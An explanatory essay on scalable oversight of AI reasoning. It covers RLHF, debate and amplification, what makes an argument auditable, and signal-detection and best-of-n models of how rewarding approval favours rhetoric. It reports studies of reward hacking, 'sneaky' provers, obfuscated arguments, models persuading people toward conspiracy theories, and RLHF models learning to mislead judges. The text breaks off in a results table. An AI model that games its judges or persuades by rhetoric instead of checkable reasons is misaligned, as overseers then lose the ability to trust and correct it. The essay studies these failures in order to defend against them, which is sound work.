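# Auditable argument as a precondition for human oversight of AI reasoning

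## How people oversee AI systems by judging their reasons

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for their supervisors to check directly. In the best-known approaches, a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, examines the support a stronger system gives for an answer and decides whether to accept the answer. During training, the judge's verdict also acts as a reward, so it affects what the system learns to do as well as which of its answers people use.

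The most direct way to check an answer is to work it out again, but nobody can do that for a growing share of AI output. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, put its length at 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Within a day, other mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several proof checkers. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, called the text "basically incomprehensible" to human readers. Nobody had to judge Claude's reasons, because software could check each one.

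Most work has no equivalent of a proof checker, and experts may not have time to review even the work they could follow. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and remarks by researchers who have largely stopped reading it. They argue that AI output threatens to become too much for people to oversee long before it becomes too hard for experts to understand. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic.

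An overseer who cannot redo the work can still ask for the reasons behind it and judge those. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that oversight must stay reliable even when the overseer "cannot reproduce the reasoning or computation it assesses". The judge has a different job in each of three methods, which are human feedback training, debate and amplification. Developers already use human feedback training widely, but debate and amplification are still research proposals. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI lab has used scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

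### Human feedback training

Human feedback training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Its modern form goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognize good behavior but cannot easily demonstrate it or write a formula for it, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip.

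The method begins with ratings. A person watches two clips of the robot, each a second or two long, and says which is better. A second neural network, the reward model, then learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the total scores of clips A and B, the model puts the probability that the person prefers A at

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

If two clips have equal scores, the predicted probability that the person prefers either one is one half. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring clip to about 73%, on the same principle as chess ratings. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behavior to raise the predicted score, and the person compares new clips. Teaching the robot to do a backflip took around 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practiced for about 70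 hours in simulation. The reward model therefore scored nearly everything the robot did in place of the person.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to text. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers for a first round of training and then ranked the model's answers from best to worst. They trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then trained the language model to score well on the reward model. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without this training. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that the procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own contractors and researchers.

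Human judgment enters only when raters compare outputs, and the reward model extrapolates from those comparisons. The method assumes that raters can tell better from worse by looking. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Random errors average out as comparisons accumulate, but consistent biases do not. If raters tend to prefer a confident tone, the model will learn to reward confidence.

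A system can then engage in reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what its developers wanted, by exploiting errors in how people or programs assign rewards. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case with a human judge. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene, which helped the raters see depth. They also acknowledged that the algorithm's performance is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition" about what looks correct. A language model has many more ways to mislead its judges than this robot had, because its output can include an argument for its own correctness.

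### Debate

Debate tries to help the judge by adding an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it for questions on which a person cannot tell whether an answer is right, even with an explanation attached, because the flaw is too subtle to find unaided. Their game has five steps:

1. Two AI debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
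3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each debater to win as often as it can.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a choice of vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather in February, because each debater uses its turns on the point most likely to decide the matter. The judge therefore sees only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments and replies. If both players are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, much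 as an amateur can learn something about an opening move from one game between two Go masters.

They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In the analogy, an algorithm H replaces the human judge. H runs in polynomial time, the usual definition of "reasonably fast". Alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If a powerful system proposes an answer and H only has to check it, the pair can solve the problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. If two powerful systems, Alice and Bob, take turns making moves, Alice can force a win if she has an opening such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on, until H rules for her. With polynomially many moves, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains P and NP and that researchers believe is far larger.

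Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can be enough. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number and gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half, and Bob again picks the faulty part, until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add up a few counts and check whether one number is prime.

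The case for debate rests on a claim that Irving and colleagues call central, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to make the lie consistent with all the surrounding facts, and an honest opponent can refute it by finding one inconsistency. They hoped that, if the claim holds, two well-trained debaters would end up telling the truth as convincingly as they could. They called the claim an empirical one that might be true in some settings and false in others. In their first test, which offered modest support, a judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified 59.4% of digits correctly when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. But the judge was an image classifier and the debaters could not misreport a pixel, so the test had little bearing on rhetoric.

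In debate the judge's assessment comes at the end, and its object has changed. As *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, the human judge "assesses arguments rather than the underlying task". The algorithm H always rules correctly on the last small step. A person may not, and Irving and colleagues listed several reasons to worry about that:

- People are prone to belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have no way back.
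- The judge may not understand the debate, for instance when it turns on one inference in a proof of several thousand pages.
- If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker point was misleading, the rules of the game favor Alice. The judge may still side with Bob.
- Training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive.

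Irving and colleagues suggested three partial remedies: selecting better judges, training them, or taking a majority vote among several. The complexity argument implies that a judge above some threshold of competence is good enough, but nobody knew whether people meet that threshold. The researchers also expected skilled debaters to try to change the judge's biases, which would help if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify and do harm otherwise. They considered an honest admission of ignorance an acceptable failure, but thought successful lies "could be disastrous".

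Later theory has fixed some of the formal weaknesses. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) noted that the original scheme could require the honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps, and introduced protocols that need only a polynomial number. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a deeper objection to the analogy, arguing that an AI system's advantage over people probably has less to do with computation than with facts about the world that it has learned and they have not. If so, narrowing a dispute to one small claim is of limited use to a judge who has no independent way of telling whether the claim is true. None of this theory makes the human judge any harder to sway, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that a lying model can win by being more convincing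 than the one telling the truth.

### Amplification

Amplification breaks a hard question into parts that a person can handle. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei designed it for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network (*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, 2018). On such tasks, developers tend to train on a measurable stand-in, such as user satisfaction. Christiano and his colleagues warned that a system maximizing user satisfaction might "effectively manipulate users into providing high ratings".

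One example is a person choosing between two designs for a public transit system. In the decomposition step, the person splits the question into smaller ones about each design's usefulness, cost and risks. Copies of the current AI model answer these, and a sub-question that is still too hard can be split again. In the recombination step, the person weighs the sub-answers and chooses a design, which involves value judgments such as how much disruption a better service is worth. The model then trains on the result, learning to give in a single step the answer that the person and the copies reached together.

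Then the cycle repeats with the improved model. At the start, the model answers at random and the person does all the work. Once the model has learned to answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which it then learns too. To save the person effort, another model learns to imitate how they choose sub-questions and combine the answers. If all goes well, the final system approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of that person would conclude.

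In amplification, the person uses judgment at every node of the tree, both in choosing sub-questions and in deciding what the sub-answers add up to. This judgment matters more than in a debate because amplification has no outside measure of a good answer, and the goal is defined only by how the person coordinates copies of the model. The key assumption, according to the amplification paper by Christiano and colleagues, is that a person working with several copies can do better than one copy alone. This requires the person to weigh each sub-answer correctly. If the person accepted a wrong but persuasive sub-answer, the error would pass into the answer above it and then into the training data.

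In the basic version, the model gains nothing by pleasing the person because it only learns to copy finished answers. That protection may not last. The paper predicts that many important applications will instead learn a reward function from the combined system and train the model to maximize it, in which case the model would again gain by seeking approval.

Their experiments used a hand-coded program, instead of a person, to decompose five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, which shows that the training loop can be stable. The paper says that the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

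Debate is closely related to amplification. Geoffrey Irving recalled in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that debate "became a variant of that scheme", with successive arguments serving to break down the problem. According to the 2018 debate paper, debate relies on the assumption that lying to a human judge is harder than arguing against a lie, while amplification relies on lying being harder than *questioning* a lie, with a person choosing the questions.

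### AI judges and consultancy

The judge in any of these methods can be another AI model, and often is. People are slow and expensive, and no program can mark the answers for tasks such as creative writing or experimental design. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that training in such areas relies heavily on ratings from human experts, language models, or both. Commonly, the AI judge marks answers against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and its marks are turned into a reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks but make it depend strongly on the judge's quality. It also argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, which is somewhat reassuring, though perhaps less so where the errors all favor whatever wins approval.

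AI judges also have biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites studies in which single AI judges favored answers for their length or their position in a list. According to *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), AI judges often evaluate answers "by reading them alone", without running code or looking anything up. Like a hurried person, such a judge has only the text to go on. Some of its mistakes also do more harm than others. Elasky and colleagues point out that rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, while accepting a bad one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

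To test whether an opponent helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In some versions, the judge can question the adviser. In many experiments, researchers assign the adviser an answer, which is wrong half the time. Elasky and colleagues prefer "open" consultancy, in which the adviser defends an answer it produced itself, because making it argue for something it would not endorse can make consultancy look weaker than it is.

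Consultancy is also closer to ordinary use than debate is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a user typically reviews one model's answer, with nobody arguing the other side. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research, Sam Bowman was wary of any arrangement in which a model makes its case and a person approves it if it looks good, because this requires human reasoning to be close to infallible. Adding a second debater reduces that concern but doesn't remove it. Bowman left open whether there are kinds of argument that people misjudge however often someone corrects them.

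Human feedback training, debate and amplification all need verdicts that follow the merits of the case, and a rule against false statements would not ensure this. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can shape what the judge takes away by choosing which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. Flattery, repetition and exaggerated fear can also sway a judge, though they have no bearing on whether the answer is right. All three oversight methods therefore seem to need auditable argument, in which the judge is persuaded by stated reasons that can be checked. This leaves open which kinds of influence developers must keep out of an AI system's dealings with its judge, and whether the answer changes when the conclusion is true.

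## What makes an argument auditable

Suppose a hospital has an AI system review its patient records, and the system concludes that a drug protocol the hospital has trusted for years is killing patients. The system is right, but the hospital's board believes the protocol is safe. The board has to judge the case, and the system could send it any of four messages:

- (a) the data and the analysis
- (b) the same material with one typical patient's story
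- (c) the same material with flattery of the board
- (d) the same material with an unusually harrowing patient's story

Any of these might bring the board to the truth, but they would not all do it through argument that the board can audit. An auditable argument meets three conditions:

1. The reasons are on the record.
2. The judge can check them.
3. The judge's belief changes because of them.

A message can state every reason in a form the judge can check and still persuade in some other way. If the flattery in message (c), rather than the data, wins the board over, the board would have accepted a worse analysis just as readily, even though it could have checked the data. Non-rational persuasion always has this flaw, however complete and honest the accompanying evidence is.

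### Reasons on the record

An argument can fall short by leaving out reasons against its conclusion, as well as by leaving out reasons for it. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her pro-choice position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and she withholds them so that he will reach what she believes is the right conclusion. Everything she does tell him is accurate and relevant. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and argues that it wrongs Bob, who has not agreed to hear a curated case.

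By this standard, the record should include any evidence the system has that the judge would want to weigh. Suppose one ward had fewer deaths under the drug protocol, and the system attributes this to the ward's younger patients. If the record omitted that ward, the argument would be simpler, but the board couldn't check whether age explains the difference.

Breakey makes an exception for speakers who are short of time, who may concentrate on their strongest points, and another for one-sided advocacy that listeners expect and can allow for, as jurors do with lawyers. Debate between AI systems seems to fit the second exception, since the judge knows that each side is trying to win and each side can supply what the other leaves out. A board with a single AI adviser has no opposing side to fill in omissions and would normally expect a complete account.

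### Reasons the judge can check

Legibility is how easily a judge can follow a piece of reasoning and find its errors. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) treats it as part of rational persuasion. The paper classes the use of technical terms that the audience cannot understand as "manipulation masked as rational persuasion", even if the argument is sound. Message (a) could fail in this way if nobody on the board, or advising it, can read the statistics.

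*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could make a model's solutions more legible, using GPT-4-family models and grade-school math problems, which are easy by current standards. Training a model only to get the right answer made it more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimized ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

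The researchers then tried a game between a large model, the prover, and a verifier that had used roughly a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. Each round had three steps:

1. They trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. They told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and a sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that it found convincing.
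3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so that old tricks would stop working.

The game aims for completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind. Kirchner and colleagues proved that a perfect version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold, but in practice they could only approximate these properties.

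Seventy-five contractors then judged solutions to test whether the benefit carried over to people. They had 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and made 15,983 judgments in total. Over successive rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and more often correct. However, the game raised accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone, a shortfall known as the legibility tax.

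The evidence on deceptive solutions is weaker. People seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, but this result comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. The verifier's size also mattered. Training was unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller still, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The method also needs problems with known answers, which overseers of new work often won't have.

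Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. The solver is trained only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solution in a form that a verifier can check and has to keep the solver's answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0%, the translator 56.9% and a model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game 22.3%. Kim and Lee suggest that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover could not reason before writing its proof. They did not test legibility on people, though they noticed that the translations became shorter and more structured. When the solver's answer is wrong, as it was on 43% of the problems, the translator still has to argue for it, so the verifier has to be good enough to reject the argument.

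### Good support and actual reasoning

The translator's output can be a good argument for an answer that the solver reached in some other way. Whether an argument supports its conclusion is a separate question from whether the system actually used that reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility in terms of checking the solution, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". Kim and Lee call a translator "faithful" if it keeps the solver's answer, but elsewhere in AI research a faithful explanation is usually one that reflects how the model reached its answer.

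If the board only has to decide whether to stop the drug protocol, it needs to know whether the data show that the protocol kills. The system's statistical case could be sound even if it first flagged the deaths because of a pattern it cannot put into words. Before deciding whether to let the system run other protocols unsupervised, the board also needs to know how the system actually reasons, which an auditable argument may not reveal.

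Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's working notes to be legible may make the model less accurate and more likely to hide its intentions. They therefore suggest a separate step to translate the notes.

### Errors that nobody can locate

An argument can be detailed and easy to follow at every step, yet contain an error that nobody can find. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after encountering it in debates between people about physics. In the prime-counting example of debate, Bob wins because he can always say which half of Alice's count is wrong. The problem arises when a debater knows that some part of the opponent's argument is false but cannot tell which.

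An example adapted from theirs, about factoring large numbers, shows how this can happen. A computer can quickly prove that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding any of its factors. Such a number must have a factor no larger than its square root. Suppose Alice insists that the number is prime because it has no factor in the lower part of that range and none in the upper part. Bob can prove that at least one of these claims is false. To say which, he has to work out where a factor lies, which takes vastly more computation with published methods than his proof did. Alice can reply that Bob's proof must contain a mistake, though she can't locate it either. If a judge checks only a few steps of a long argument like this, they will probably find nothing wrong on either side.

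*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution. Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither can find the flaw, Bob wins. This protects the judge from obfuscated arguments, but it also excludes some correct ones, because Alice can reliably win only with an argument that would survive small changes in the probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability, and in 2026 they corrected an error in their original definition of it.

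Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a question are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the true share is at most half, so she must be wrong about at least one-sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from the two-thirds she cited, and his chance of catching an error is at least

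(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

Ten independent picks would raise this to about 94%. But if Alice relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one could overturn her conclusion, so Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that her argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses.

Debate saves more work when each paper's claim must itself be broken down. With three levels like the two-thirds example, one run of the debate catches an error at least 1 time in 64 (4³), so about 300 runs would catch one with 99% probability. The full tree would have nearly a million claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better on such problems if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's verdicts without any information about how they reach them.

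Both protocols make a judge who examines a small part of an argument more likely to learn something about the whole. Like the earlier theory of debate, they still rely on the judge to rule correctly on that part.

### Reasons that do the persuading

*Legal Persuasion in the Age of AI* (Sarra, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, a psychological effect, from persuasiveness, an argument's ability to withstand rational objections. A persuasive argument in this sense may persuade nobody, for instance because the listener is prejudiced. The board might read message (a), find no fault with it and keep the protocol anyway. Propaganda can do the opposite, winning people over with a case that would not survive scrutiny, whereas an auditable argument has to persuade because it is good.

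An experiment can establish this, but reading the message cannot. If the reasons are what persuade judges, changing only the presentation should not change their verdicts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, ran such a test with 369 people, who each read an AI-written debate about which suspect had committed the crime in a detective story. In some versions, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, for example by adding jargon. The facts of the story stayed the same, but verdicts moved toward the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

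The size of this effect may not carry over to ordinary debates. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, and the longer versions contained an extra supporting reason as well as extra words. Still, the presentation affected the judges' decisions even though they had both sides' arguments in front of them and had to mark every turn as read.

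### Rational persuasion, non-rational persuasion and manipulation

Rational persuasion changes a belief by offering reasons and evidence that bear on whether the belief is true. Non-rational persuasion uses means that do not depend on such reasons, such as flattery, repetition or fear out of proportion to the facts.

El-Sayed and colleagues similarly distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation in text from AI systems. They call text rationally persuasive if it is likely to influence people's beliefs, preferences or behavior by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative text exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's decision-making. It may bypass reason by working outside a person's awareness, or counter reason by arousing feelings that the person notices but that conflict with their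 better judgment.

They concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", because one conversation often contains both. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and also shame a client about their body.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, discusses several definitions and their problems:

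- Some say that manipulation bypasses rational deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. This sets the bar so high that it excludes guilt trips and exaggeration, which most people would call manipulative.
- Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. This fits deception and many cognitive biases, but the target of nagging or peer pressure usually knows exactly what is going on.
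- Others treat manipulation as a kind of trickery. As *Interpersonal Manipulation* explains this account, the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks violates the norms for beliefs, desires or emotions. The paper itself rejects the account.

In Breakey's example, Anna manipulates Bob using only good reasons, which raises a further difficulty. The philosopher Christian Tarsney instead defines manipulation by its effects on people.

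An overseer can decide whether an argument is auditable without settling whether flattery counts as manipulation. Flattery may be too obvious to be hidden influence, and El-Sayed and colleagues list it as a way of building trust and rapport, separately from "manipulative strategies" such as fearmongering. But if flattery changes the board's verdict, the change did not come from the argument's reasons, whether or not the flattery was manipulative.

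### Classifying the four messages

The reasons are on the record in all four messages. If the board or its advisers can also check the analysis, the messages differ only in what is likely to influence the board.

| Message | What might move the board | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Data and analysis | The evidence | Rational persuasion |
| (b) With a typical patient's story | The evidence, including a representative case, and the feelings it arouses | Mostly rational, but disputed |
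| (c) With flattery | The board's good opinion of itself | Non-rational persuasion |
| (d) With an unusually harrowing story | Horror out of proportion to the evidence | Non-rational persuasion |

One way to test each addition is to ask whether the system could have used it equally well if the protocol were safe. The flattery in message (c) would work for any conclusion. The harrowing story in message (d) is almost as flexible, because a large hospital can probably find one terrible death under any treatment it uses often. That death may be real and accurately described, but it is weak evidence that the protocol kills more patients than the alternatives do.

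The typical story in message (b) is harder to reuse, because it is typical only if it matches the pattern in the data, which the board can check. It may also contain relevant information missing from a table of death rates, such as how the harm develops and which early signs the staff missed. But the board may give one vivid case more weight than hundreds of others in the dataset. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account, but whether an emotion can itself be a reason is disputed.

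Message (d) would be more honest if it labeled the harrowing case as exceptional, and a careful board might then give the case less weight. But if the board still decided out of horror, it would have reached the right conclusion in a way that could just as easily have led it to abandon a safe drug.

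## How rewarding a judge's approval teaches persuasion

A hospital board that decides out of horror will sometimes be right, so the harm from deciding this way becomes clear only over many verdicts. The harm grows if developers also use the verdicts as rewards, because training then favors whatever made the board say yes. Two simple models give a rough idea of how large the harm is and when it occurs.

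### The cost to a single verdict

Signal detection theory is a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, such as whether a blip on a radar screen is an aircraft. To apply it here, suppose the board reviews hundreds of reports from its AI system. Each report concludes that some treatment is harmful, and half are right. The board forms an impression of how strong each report's case is, which we call the report's apparent support. Right reports have more apparent support on average, but some wrong ones look strong and some right ones look weak.

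The board's accuracy depends on two quantities. Discriminability (d′) is the gap, in standard deviations, between the average apparent support for right and wrong reports. The decision criterion (c) is how much apparent support the board requires to accept a report.

Suppose that apparent support follows a bell-shaped normal distribution in both groups, with an average of 0 for wrong reports, an average of 2 for right ones and a standard deviation of 1 for each. Then d′ = 2. The best criterion is halfway between the averages, at c = 1, and the board gets 84% of its verdicts right. In general, the best possible accuracy is

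Φ(d′/2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average.

Now let the reports contain rhetorical force, meaning anything that raises apparent support without adding to the reasons. Its effect depends on which reports have it:

| Rhetorical force | d′ | Best criterion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 84% |
| One unit in every report | 2 | 2 | 84% |
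| Varies independently of truth (standard deviation 1) | 1.41 | 1 | 76% |
| One unit in wrong reports only | 1 | 1.5 | 69% |
| One unit in right reports only | 3 | 1.5 | 93% |

If every report flatters the board equally, both averages rise by one unit, and the board can restore its accuracy by raising its criterion from 1 to 2. If it keeps the old criterion, it accepts half of the wrong reports and its accuracy falls to 74%. To adjust, the board has to realize that the reports have become more flattering but no better, which is hard if it never finds out which ones were right.

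When rhetorical force varies from report to report regardless of truth, adjusting the criterion doesn't restore the board's accuracy. The averages for true and false reports are still two units apart, but the standard deviation within each group grows from 1 to √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, so d′ falls from 2 to about 1.41. The board could recover its accuracy only by working out how much of each report's appeal came from rhetoric and subtracting it.

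Rhetoric does the most damage when only the wrong reports contain it, which could happen if a system resorts to it when it runs out of good reasons. The board can limit its losses by raising the criterion to 1.5, but it then rejects 31% of right reports instead of 16%, even though those reports contain no rhetoric.

### Persuasion that favors the truth

The last row of the table shows that persuasion can also help. If a device adds an average of a units more to right reports than to wrong ones, and its force varies with standard deviation s, the board's best accuracy becomes

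Φ( (d′ + a) / (2√(1 + s²)) ).

A device therefore informs the board only if it works better for true claims than for false ones, and a slight advantage may not be enough. With d′ = 2 and s = 1, the advantage has to be 0.83 units just to offset the noise the device adds.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made a similar distinction in his 2017 essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*. He called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it is stronger in the hands of people who are right, and he called rhetoric and violence symmetric weapons because they work equally well for everyone. In the signal detection model, even a symmetric weapon such as rhetoric does harm if some reports contain more of it than others.

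*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the truth has an advantage in conversations with an AI system. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Across several leading models, they found no consistent advantage for the truth. The models could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it.

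Some of the results were more encouraging. Arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections could reverse the effect of arguments for them. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories. This suggests the asymmetry comes partly from the rules the persuader must follow, since a ban on false statements hinders someone defending a falsehood more than someone arguing against it.

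Participants also rated the model as more informative and collaborative when it had argued *for* the conspiracy theory, and reported more trust in AI afterwards. Costello and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, but if a developer had, the misleading conversations would have received higher rewards.

### Selecting for approval

The effect of such rewards is easiest to calculate for best-of-n selection, in which a system writes several answers and the developer keeps the one the judge rates highest. Suppose the system writes 100 answers to a question and the judge gives each a score

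S = Q + R,

where Q is the answer's quality and R is its rhetorical force. Both follow normal distributions with an average of 0, and neither predicts the other. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 and rhetoric a standard deviation of σ. The expected quality of the winner follows in four steps:

1. The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²).
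2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the winner an expected score of 2.51 × √(1 + σ²).
3. Quality contributes 1/(1 + σ²) of the variance in the scores. With normal distributions, it also accounts for that share of the winner's score on average.
4. Multiplying the winner's expected score by quality's share gives an expected quality of 2.51/√(1 + σ²).

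| Standard deviation of rhetoric (σ) | Winner's expected quality | Winner's expected rhetorical force |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

Rewarding approval still improves quality in this model, but much less efficiently. Even in the bottom row, the winner is better than a typical answer, which has a quality of 0. But with σ = 2, choosing from 1,000 answers gives an expected quality of 1.45, slightly less than a judge immune to rhetoric would get from ten. The winner is also far more persuasive than a typical answer, so the judge is less likely to notice if it is wrong.

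The conclusion that quality rises depends on the assumptions, and some of them may fail in practice. Quality and rhetoric may trade off against each other, for instance if admitting uncertainty makes an answer better but less convincing. If their correlation is ρ, the winner's expected quality becomes

2.51 × (1 + ρσ) / √(1 + σ² + 2ρσ).

This is negative whenever ρσ is below −1. With σ = 2 and a correlation of −0.7, the winner has an expected quality of −0.68, so the developer would do better picking an answer at random. The shape of the distributions also matters. If extreme rhetorical force is much more common than a normal distribution implies, the highest scores come almost entirely from rhetoric, and the winner's quality falls back toward the average as the number of answers grows.

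Training also differs from choosing among a fixed set of answers because it changes which answers the system writes. If rhetoric is easier to improve than quality, most of the improvement will be in rhetoric. If the system cannot improve the quality of its answers, it can earn more reward only through rhetoric. This last case matters for the best-known experiment on the subject.

### An experiment with human judges

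Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether standard training on human feedback makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate, even when nobody intends this. Earlier researchers had produced misleading models on purpose, for example by instructing them to deceive.

They used two tasks. In the reading task, a model saw a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Both models had about seven billion parameters. The researchers first trained them to imitate good examples, then trained them further by reinforcement learning with one of three rewards:

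- For reading, a general reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.
- Also for reading, a specialized reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about similar passages.
- For programming, a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest of a problem's tests. A pilot study had shown that human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

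The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge answers from before and after reinforcement learning, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
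|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
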